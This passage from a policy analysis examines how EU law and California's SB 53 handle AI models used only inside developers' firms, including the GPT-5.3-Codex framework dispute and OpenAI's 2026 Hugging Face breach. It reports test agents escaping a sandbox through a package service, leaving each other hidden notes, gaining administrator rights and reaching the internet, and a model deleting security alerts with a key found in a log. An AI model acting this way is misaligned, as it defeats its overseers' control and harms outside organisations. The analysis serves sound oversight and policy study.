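ENISA got access through negotiation, even though the AI Office's powers had begun by the time the talks ended. As a cybersecurity agency, ENISA wants to know what a model can attack and how to defend against it, while the AI Office needs to know whether the developer has met its legal duties. Compulsory powers would not have removed the obstacle in June. If US law forbids a developer to share a model abroad, an EU demand for access would force it to break one law or the other.

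### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The dispute over research became practical after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models under test breached Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The European Commission learned of the incidents before the public did. A Commission official told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed it privately, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. It is unclear from the remark whether the companies did so because they thought the law required it.

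Both companies then gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's October article *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

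Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that by early December the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. It had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations in the EU.

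According to the same unnamed sources, the Commission may argue that the incidents amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Lawyers doubt that it can, because both incidents happened during testing and Article 2(8) exempts testing before release. The Commission's case is stronger for any model that was already on the EU market, since the exemption no longer covered testing it. For an unreleased model, the Commission would have to rely on the duty to assess risks throughout a model's life, and explain how that duty can apply to a stage that Article 2(8) exempts.

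Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. This might help the Commission because the models reached real companies, but the developers had planned to test them in closed environments. A court would have to decide whether a laboratory test becomes a real-world test when the model escapes, and its decision would matter to every developer that tests its models in-house. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the inquiries as the first enforcement test of the rules.

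### The example firm, with and without Dublin

The example firm trained its model with thirty times the computation at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and its engineers in Dublin use the model every day.

On Pistillo's reading, the firm put a system into service in the Union on the day it gave the Dublin team access, and Recital 97 treats the model inside that system as placed on the market. The research exemption doesn't apply, because the team also uses the model for ordinary coding. The firm therefore had to notify the Commission that its model had passed the threshold. It must also keep technical documentation, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and, if it has signed the Code, give the AI Office a Model Report. The maximum fine would be about $60 million, 3% of its $2 billion revenue.

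The firm's lawyers could reasonably advise it to file nothing, on the grounds that it has supplied the model to nobody, that coding and research are purely internal processes, and that a recital can't create a duty that the articles leave out. The sentence on systemic risk in Recital 97 makes that advice risky, but the firm could follow it in good faith. The AI Office would then receive no notification or report showing that the model exists.

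If instead the firm has no Dublin team and nobody in the Union uses the model, there is no "own use in the Union" and no deployer there, so only the route through Article 2(1)(c) remains. If the firm sells software in Europe and the model wrote some of the code, European customers are arguably using the model's output. A court might well reject that argument, because it would extend the Act to a huge number of foreign companies whose programmers use AI. Even if the argument succeeded, the Act would cover only the system. Recital 97 would not extend the duties to the model, because the firm would not have put the system into service in the Union.

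The model is equally capable, and equally attractive to thieves, whether or not the firm's Dublin engineers have access to it. The firm could remove them from the access list in a few minutes, but an engineer from California who used the model on a business trip to Paris might again raise the question of whether the Act covers it. The access list is on the firm's own servers, and the Act doesn't clearly require the firm to keep old versions of the list.

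An employee in Dublin would know about a model that is never released. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel, which may be the most likely way for officials to learn that such a model exists.

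## California's SB 53: confidential summaries of risk from internal use

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must now send confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which mostly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes. Because the law explicitly mentions internal use, a developer can't argue, as it could in Europe, that it owes nothing for a model it hasn't supplied to anyone.

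SB 53 grew out of Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a tougher bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. Newsom asked a group of experts what the state should do instead. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended principles based on "trust but verify". Developers would decide how to manage the risks of their models, but would have to disclose enough for others to check.

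### Which developers the law covers

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), creates two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, so coverage can begin months before a model is ready for release. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and send Cal OES summaries of risk from internal use.

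The revenue threshold spares small firms the paperwork, but it can also exempt a well-funded firm that uses its model only internally. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors, trained a frontier model and sold nothing would have no revenue, so it would not have to send Cal OES any summaries. The example firm counts as large only because its other products bring in $2 billion.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a model exceeds the computation threshold, even when its developer is well known. The total includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train is below the threshold, but another 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would bring it above, to 1.1 × 10^26. For an internal model, only the developer's logs would show when that happened. If the developer planned the extra training from the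 start, the law already applied then, but outsiders wouldn't know about those plans.

Outside counts of the firms that owe summaries to Cal OES have ranged from one to five. In September 2025, the San Francisco Public Press listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Four months later, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group Institute for Law & AI, identified OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only one known to be large. Both counts could be right, since the law may cover a company whose training computation the public doesn't know.

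SB 53 doesn't create a register that would show which firms consider themselves covered. Kwon and Casper wrote that the law relies on regulators to identify covered developers independently. The legislature seems to have seen the problem, because it told the California Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page says the review will consider whether people other than the developer can verify that the law covers a firm or model. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to make them.

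### How the law reaches internal use

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, but excludes giving it to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. The developer's main public disclosure, a transparency report on each new model, is due when it deploys the model in this sense, so a model used only inside the firm doesn't need one.

The law covers internal use through its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. The risk must be that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight;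 or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

A large developer's published framework must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally", and it must cover the security of unreleased model weights. The developer has to follow its framework, so what it writes about internal use becomes legally binding.

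Every three months, the developer must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" it makes of the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models internally. The developer may choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells Cal OES in writing, and the law doesn't require Cal OES to agree.

An earlier version of the bill would have required public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models. In the final weeks of considering the bill, lawmakers replaced that requirement with confidential summaries to Cal OES, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly's privacy committee.

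### Words that developers define for themselves

Kwon and Casper pointed out that the law doesn't define "extensively". It could mean how long staff have used a model, how many of them use it, how deeply the firm has built it into other systems, or how much the firm relies on its output.

Suppose the example firm gives a new model to 20 engineers on Monday, and two weeks later 300 people have it. In the fifth week the firm gives one automated copy of the model permission to edit the code that runs its training, and cuts the number of human users to 50. A firm that counts users would probably say that extensive use began in the third week and might have ended by the fifth, while one that looks at permissions would say it began in the fifth. Either reading seems defensible, and the firm may write the one it prefers into its framework or leave "extensive" unexplained there too.

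The word "extensively" limits SB 53 less than Kwon and Casper suggested when they described extensive use as the threshold for regulatory obligations. It appears only in the passage about reviewing assessments before a decision. The duties to send summaries and to describe how the firm manages internal risk apply to "internal use" without that qualifier. A developer therefore can't skip its summaries on the grounds that only 20 people use the model.

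The law also does not define "substantially modified". A developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a substantially modified version of a model, and its framework must explain how it decides which changes count. Even a strict definition would make no difference for a purely internal model, because the report is due only on release, so the firm could retrain the model repeatedly without publishing one. The law lets the firm decide whether a written update to Cal OES before the next summary is "appropriate". If the firm decides it is not, Cal OES must wait for that summary.

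There are good reasons to leave some of this open. If lawmakers had defined extensive use in 2025 as use by more than 500 employees, for example, they would have missed a single automated system that does the work of 500 people. Developers also know their own systems far better than legislators do. But a law can require firms to choose and publish a definition so that officials can at least see which one each firm uses, and SB 53 doesn't clearly do this.

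### What a summary may leave out

SB 53 doesn't list what a summary of risk from internal use must contain, though it does require a developer reporting an incident to give the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. A developer can submit a summary without naming the models in use, saying how many people or programs have access to them, or describing what the models are allowed to do.

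The law also asks for a summary of "any" assessment, so a developer must summarise only the assessments it has made, and its own framework largely determines when it makes them. If the framework provides for one assessment of internal risk a year, three of the four quarterly summaries may contain nothing new. The summaries can also leave out problems that fall below the high threshold for catastrophic risk. Suppose an internal model keeps switching off a monitoring tool, and the firm judges that the worst likely result is $10 million of damage to its own systems. An official would surely want to know about that, but the firm could reasonably conclude that the risk was not catastrophic.

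Kwon and Casper's main objection was that Cal OES receives summaries without the evaluation data, methods or incident logs behind them, and cannot independently check them. SB 53 gives the agency no express power to demand the underlying assessment, test the model or visit the firm. It also does not generally require developers to keep logs of what their internal models do. The closest requirement is that a developer that redacts part of a published document must keep the unredacted version for five years.

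SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements, which gives developers a reason to be careful. The ban appears to cover what they tell Cal OES as well as what they publish, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It is more useful against lies than against vague summaries, and it can be enforced against a lie only if someone discovers it.

### Six weeks between two summaries

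Even an accurate and detailed summary can arrive too late. Suppose a developer sends its summaries on the last day of each calendar quarter. On 7 April, a week after the first-quarter summary, its staff start using a new model. They stop on 19 May, when the firm replaces it with a better version. The next summary is due on 30 June, twelve weeks after staff started using the model and six weeks after they stopped. Cal OES would have had no notice of the model while it was in use.

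Six weeks of internal use would, more often than not, fall entirely between two quarterly summaries. A quarter lasts about 91 days and six weeks is 42 days, so if internal use starts on a random day, the chance that a summary falls due before it ends is 42 in 91, or about 46%. If the developer chose a six-monthly schedule, and that counted as reasonable, the chance would fall to about 23%.

Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks when it announced the model on 7 April 2026. If summaries were due at the end of each calendar quarter, one would have been due on 31 March, a week before the announcement. If they were due at the end of January and April instead, the first to cover the model would have come about three weeks after the announcement. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months, long enough for about two quarterly summaries.

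If the developer releases the model, much of the missing information comes out later, because the transparency report must then summarise the firm's assessments of catastrophic risk. A model that the firm replaces without releasing gets no such report. In both cases the information is missing during the first weeks of use, when the developer knows least about how the model behaves. A short notice to Cal OES on the day internal use begins would fix the timing and take the developer little effort, though it would also give the agency more confidential information to protect.

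### Incident reports and who may read them

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, large or not, to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. Critical safety incidents are mostly events that have already caused serious harm. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which may be the police or another public safety agency instead of Cal OES. The reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use.

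The 15-day reporting period starts when the firm discovers the incident, so a firm that monitors its models closely would have to report sooner than one that doesn't. If an internal model did something reportable on 1 March and nobody at the firm read the logs until 1 May, the report would be due on 16 May.

Cal OES may also accept federal reporting rules in place of its own if they are at least as strict, even if they don't require developers to report anything to California. A developer could then comply with this part of state law by reporting an incident only to the federal government, and California would learn of it only if federal officials shared the information.

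SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and covered employees' reports from the state's public-records law, so a journalist or a rival can't obtain them through a records request. The rules on passing them to other officials differ among the three.

| Document | Who gets it | Who else may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Anyone, though the developer may redact it |
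| Transparency report | The public, when the developer releases a model | Anyone, though the developer may redact it |
| Internal-use summary | Cal OES | Only personnel with a "specific need to know" |
| Critical safety incident report | Cal OES | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, if Cal OES or the Attorney General passes it on |
| Covered employee's report | The Attorney General or a federal authority | The same bodies, if Cal OES or the Attorney General passes it on |

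Kwon and Casper described a power to transmit reports in general, but the provision names only incident reports and employees' reports, not internal-use summaries. This could matter because only the Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking the law, while Cal OES holds the summaries. Cal OES could reasonably argue that a state lawyer investigating a developer has a need to know, but the law doesn't give the lawyer a clear right to the summary that might show a breach.

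There are good reasons to keep the summaries from the public. A useful summary might explain how an internal model got past the company's monitoring, which a thief or a hostile government could use. Developers would also probably write less if they expected publication. But the summaries could be shared with other officials without being published, and those officials already handle incident reports that may be just as sensitive.

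### Who may speak up

Cal OES can't easily check a summary, so oversight depends heavily on employees who know what it left out. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with authority to act. Employees who turn out to be wrong are still protected if they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported.

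LawAI found it unclear how many people this covers. It could mean only a few members of a safety team or, on a broader reading, include anyone with some responsibility for information security, which might be a large share of an AI company's staff.

California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees when they report that their employer has broken a law. SB 53 makes that law more useful, because a firm now violates the law if it breaks its published framework. Suppose an engineer outside the safety team at the example firm sees the internal model editing files it should not touch. She may have no protection if she reports only that this is dangerous, but if the firm's framework promised to prevent such access, she can report a violation of the law and would be protected. She probably hasn't seen the confidential summary, though, so she can't tell whether the firm described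 the problem to Cal OES honestly.

Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report concerns anonymously. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except for any whom the report accuses. LawAI thought this a valuable way to get warnings to a company's board. But the law doesn't explicitly prohibit companies from trying to identify who wrote a report, and LawAI noted that they could probably do so, especially if few employees could use the channel.

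The original protections were wider. In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener promised to protect "employees and contractors". In December 2025 the San Francisco Public Press reported that amendments made between 2 and 5 September had removed contractors, advisers and most ordinary staff from the special protection. This loss is especially serious for internal systems because, as LawAI pointed out, developers often hire contractors to attack and evaluate their models. The people who know most about how an internal model fails may have no protection under either law.

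Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, told the newspaper that the narrower definition threatened transparency and accountability. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy objected to the high threshold of harm, saying that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know that a problem could cause so much damage. LawAI similarly said that a danger to 49 people would seem not to qualify. Under the law's text, a covered employee can report only certain dangers but can do so before any harm occurs, contrary to the newspaper's report that the law mostly protects people only after somebody has been hurt.

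Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, defended the compromise. He told the newspaper that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly against companies, and that developers had legitimate worries about trade secrets and bad publicity. The worry about publicity is weaker than it sounds, because SB 53 protects reports to officials and managers but does not explicitly protect disclosures to the press. His point about numbers is stronger, since a small office could struggle with hundreds of poorly informed complaints. That would justify sorting complaints carefully, but it is hard to see why it would justify denying protection to a contractor whom the company had hired to find dangerous behaviour.

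Wiener argued that the law was new in protecting reports about unsafe practices that may be legal. The newspaper replied that federal aviation, car and railway laws had protected such reports for years, and also covered contractors. For AI developers in California, the law still went further than the general whistleblower law, which protects only reports of illegal conduct.

### If the example firm files, and if it doesn't

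The example firm has four times the threshold revenue, so it is a large frontier developer even though it has never released its model. It would still be one if its Dublin engineers lost access to the model. The firm must publish a framework, follow it and send summaries to Cal OES, but it does not have to publish a transparency report.

If a firm complies, the public can infer from the framework it publishes under SB 53 that it has trained, or is training, a frontier model. Cal OES learns a little more from the first summary, which might report in two paragraphs that the firm assessed the catastrophic risks of using its model for coding and research and found them acceptable. An official who wanted to know what the model could do to the firm's systems, or which tests supported that conclusion, would have to ask, and the firm could decline.

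If the firm files nothing, officials can still notice that a big AI company in their state has no framework on its website and ask why. But SB 53 alone doesn't let them demand the training logs that would answer the question.

### The first year of "trust but verify"

Cal OES handles reports through its cybersecurity centre. The agency's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal for developers and the public, and quotes the law's sentence on internal-use summaries. Michael Chen, who helped write a major study of how the state should carry out the law, has since joined the agency's staff.

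Starting in January 2027, Cal OES must produce annual reports with anonymised totals, but these have to cover only critical safety incidents. The Attorney General must produce a similar report on disclosures by covered employees. Neither report has to include how many internal-use summaries arrived, how many firms sent them or whether anyone found them useful. Unless Cal OES or the developers volunteer this information, the public will not know whether this part of the law works.

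*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the study that Chen worked on, makes the best case for SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, published it in November. It says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the technical knowledge, design their own risk management, but it requires them to disclose evidence about it and allows government to check their claims. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the bill, had earlier called this "evidence-generating policy".

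Unlike the EU's approach, SB 53 already avoids Kwon and Casper's circle, in which a regulator must know about a system before she can ask about it. A law-abiding developer has to report its risks from internal use before anyone asks, and it cannot plausibly argue that the law excludes internal use. A modest duty that clearly applies may produce more information than a demanding one that lawyers can dispute for years.

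SB 53 is weak on verification. Its text does not clearly give government bodies the power to verify what companies tell them about internal use, although Singer and colleagues described the approach as one that does. The Attorney General can obtain documents in a lawsuit, but she needs some reason to bring one. Independent audits would have helped, and the experts' report had recommended them, but the San Francisco Public Press reported in September 2025 that lawmakers had removed an audit requirement shortly before passage. Developers must still describe how they use outside assessors, which is easier than having to let an auditor in.

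The argument from evidence also depends on legislators seeing the evidence. They may receive incident reports, but the law gives them no clear way to see internal-use summaries, even anonymised ones. If the summaries showed that developers were taking large risks with internal models, the legislators who could strengthen the law might never find out.

More than a year after Newsom signed SB 53, Singer and colleagues wrote that its effect would still depend on choices such as which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident information. They also wrote that California needed to improve its ability to evaluate models, make sure the government received enough information on serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, a risk that would arise largely through internal use. Some contributors have since joined companies with an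 interest in the outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the experts' group behind the 2025 report, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the study, is at OpenAI.

Pho reported in September that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI breach, and that Wiener considered this a mistake (*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Later that month Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On 18 November his office announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Mandatory standards would be a considerable change, because under SB 53 each developer writes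 most of the safety rules it has to follow.

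## The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute: judging a violation by the company's own wording

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow the safety framework it writes. Whether the developer has complied therefore depends on how it worded the framework, and on facts about its models that often only its staff know. The first public dispute came within six weeks of the law taking effect, when a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking a promise about internal use.

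### The rating and the complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported. But OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level, and could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

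The levels come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model is rated High for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A High rating calls for several protections. OpenAI described at length how it would stop customers misusing the model, but the dispute was about safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

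The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and so had probably broken SB 53. OpenAI answered that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that autonomy. OpenAI had already given this reading in a note in the system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the law's sponsors, replied, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

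### Two readings of one clause

The clause is in a table with columns for the capability, the risk it creates and the safeguards. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. The words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" are in the risk column, which describes a model that gets around OpenAI's monitoring and so undermines the company's ability to track every other risk.

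OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. Under the framework, the safeguards are "risk-specific", and staff are to choose them by first working out how the harm could plausibly happen. If the harm requires autonomy and the model has none, the safeguards would have nothing to prevent. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 version written before the dispute, lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, but signals uncertainty by adding "probably".

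The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The safeguards column has its own conditions, such as "for external deployment", so the drafters could have added autonomy there if they had meant it as a condition. Appendix C.2, which the clause cites, lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that it has dealt with misalignment, and suggests autonomy tests as evidence. Lack of autonomy is therefore one way to meet the requirement, and OpenAI would still have to make that case in a written Safeguards Report to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee.

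Even on OpenAI's own reading, its position depended on the model's long-range autonomy, which it could not measure well. The company acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this and relied on proxies, which are tests of related abilities. It added safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure about the model's hacking ability, but went without them when it was unsure about autonomy.

The system card's evidence on long-range autonomy is mixed. US government testers saw the model still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. In one simulated attack, it found a key in a log and used it to delete the alerts it had set off, and it kept trying similar tricks after OpenAI closed the gap. But it solved none of the challenges in one of the security firm Irregular's tests, which covered multi-stage attacks, and in others it sometimes gave up or asked for hints. A careful expert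 could conclude that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but the published results don't prove it.

### What an investigator would need

Even after a ruling on what the clause means, an investigator would need more facts to decide whether OpenAI violated it. Under the Midas Project's reading, she would have to find out whether internal use was "large-scale", which the framework doesn't define, and how good the safeguards were; under OpenAI's, how autonomous the model was.

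| Evidence needed | What was public in February 2026 | What was not |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the clause | The framework, and OpenAI's later note on what it meant | Drafts and emails from when OpenAI wrote it |
| Autonomy tests | The name of one proxy test, and OpenAI's conclusion | The pass mark, if there was one, and the committee's reasoning |
| Records of internal use | That OpenAI monitored internal use of its Codex models | When staff began using this model, how many did, and what it was allowed to do |
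| Safeguards in place | That OpenAI reviewed the model's actions only after the event | Whether other controls, such as limits on access, made up for that |

OpenAI itself published the most damaging fact, writing in the system card that its monitoring would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks", because a review after the event can't prevent harm. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing this, but outsiders could read about the monitoring only because the company had released the model. If the example firm made the same promise and gave a similar model only to its staff, it would not have to publish a transparency report, and the Midas Project would have nothing to compare with the framework.

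The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No independent body can settle such a dispute before a model ships, as Gallagher pointed out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's records.

The July breach of Hugging Face weakened OpenAI's defence for its later models. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, Nolan (2026) wrote that the models involved had reportedly worked independently for days, which would seem to count as long-range autonomy. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now. But by July OpenAI had published a different document to satisfy SB 53.

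### The new framework and the Astra complaint

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 as its framework under California's SB 53. The document doesn't repeat the disputed clause. It covers released models, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that they get around oversight. The Preparedness Framework remains in use, but in July Nolan described it as a voluntary commitment. OpenAI could therefore argue that violating it is no longer illegal. Gallagher described a similar arrangement at Anthropic, where the document written for SB 53 is vaguer than the voluntary policy.

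In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law at least three times that year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, wrote that the new framework sets out risk tiers from one to three. OpenAI had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It had also published no assessment of "loss of control", the risk that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down.

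OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the new document explained how its practices fit the legal requirements.

The complaint about missing tiers is weaker than it first appears. OpenAI promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and did not explicitly promise to publish them. For cybersecurity, the third tier has almost the same definition as "Critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did publish a Critical rating for Astra, so readers lost little when it left out the matching tier number.

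The missing assessment of loss of control is harder to excuse. In the new framework, OpenAI describes those tiers as largely exploratory, but it also says that it currently estimates the probability and severity of this risk and publishes "details of these assessments" when a model launches. The Preparedness Framework has no equivalent category, so pointing to it doesn't make up for the omission. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI made the assessment and kept it private or never made one.

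Neither complaint is known to have led to a fine. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI over the breach in late September, while also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in November. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) reported claims about the breach and OpenAI's response to the investigation, but none about the February clause or the missing tiers.

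### When a $1 million fine deters

Under SB 53's penalty section (California Legislature, *California § 22757.15*, 2025), a large developer that fails to follow its own framework owes up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The section makes no exception for good-faith misreadings of the framework, though a court might treat an honest mistake as less severe.

Gallagher compared the $1 million with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. A more useful comparison is with what a firm gains from the violation. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the state finds the violation, sues and wins. On money alone, compliance pays only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain, so that chance must be greater than the gain divided by the fine.

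Suppose the example firm has promised to have safeguards in place before wide internal use, and they aren't ready. It has 1,000 engineers, each costing $1,000 a working day, and the new model would save a fifth of their time. Each working day of delay would cost the firm $200,000. The table assumes that a court would impose the full $1 million.

| Delay needed to keep the promise | Gain from breaking it | Chance of detection at which compliance pays |
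|---|---|---|
| 1 working day | $200,000 | Above 20% |
| 3 working days | $600,000 | Above 60% |
| 5 working days | $1 million | None; the firm breaks even if detection is certain |
| 10 working days | $2 million | None; the firm is $1 million ahead even if detection is certain |

Installing serious safeguards could easily take more than a week. The chance of detection is probably also low for a model that never leaves the firm. If it is 5%, the expected penalty is $50,000, which the firm would recover in two hours of an eight-hour day.

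A higher cap on penalties would give firms more reason to comply. A California Legislature analysis of the bill records that lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Under the original cap, the example firm would do better to accept a ten-day delay than risk the penalty if the chance of detection were above 20%. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that the earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed, capped penalties at 10% of the cost of computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If the example firm had spent $100 million on computation, it would have faced up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

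### What the sum leaves out

The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If each of the three models in the September complaint counted as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million. If each day counted as a separate violation, as under New York City's hiring law, the fines could soon exceed what a company gains from the violations.

If a firm has a 20% chance of being caught each time it commits a violation, five violations raise its chance of being caught at least once to about 67%. But the firm also gains five times, so repetition alone doesn't make any single violation less profitable. Later violations would become less profitable if the first case led to closer scrutiny or larger fines, but SB 53 sets no higher cap on fines for repeat offenders.

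Bad publicity may hurt a firm more than the fine by driving away customers or staff, though this also depends on somebody finding out. A firm also risks lawsuits under other laws. The November suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Such a case could cost far more than $1 million. Many managers would keep a safety promise without calculating whether it was profitable, if only because an accident could damage their own company.

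The calculation also leaves out a firm's option to change its promise rather than wait or break it. Johnston told Nolan that under SB 53 a company is supposed to choose its own plan, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it". OpenAI could have added a few words about autonomy to its clause before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which would have left little to dispute. A larger fine might therefore lead firms to write narrower promises instead of installing better safeguards.

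Minimum standards written by someone other than the company would prevent that. Dean Ball has argued that AI changes too fast for policymakers to write good standards. Gallagher largely accepted this and suggested copying financial accounting, where a private body of experts writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees that body.

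## The Hugging Face breach: an internal test, an unclear reporting duty and a lawsuit

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to Cal OES. It is doubtful that OpenAI had to report this breach, although most people would expect such a rule to cover it. When California sued OpenAI in November, it relied on much older laws.

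### Warnings from May to early July

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, programs that can run commands and take many steps without a person's help. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from carrying out cyberattacks, so that it could see the most the models could do. It ran the agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no direct internet access. The agents got out through the one internal service they could reach, which fetched software packages for them.

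In a technical report on the breach published in August, OpenAI dated the first signs of trouble to 8 May, two months before the intrusion. An agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't open. It tried to break into the package service to get online, and failed. Within days, other agents were leaving each other notes in the service to ask for missing files. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the service as a message board, and saw some of the forbidden internet access.

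On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into the network, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents' activity crashed the service late on 4 July. Staff who investigated the next day found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, blocked the weak points they knew about and told the software's maker about the flaw. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The following day, agents got back onto the internet through another flaw that nobody had known about.

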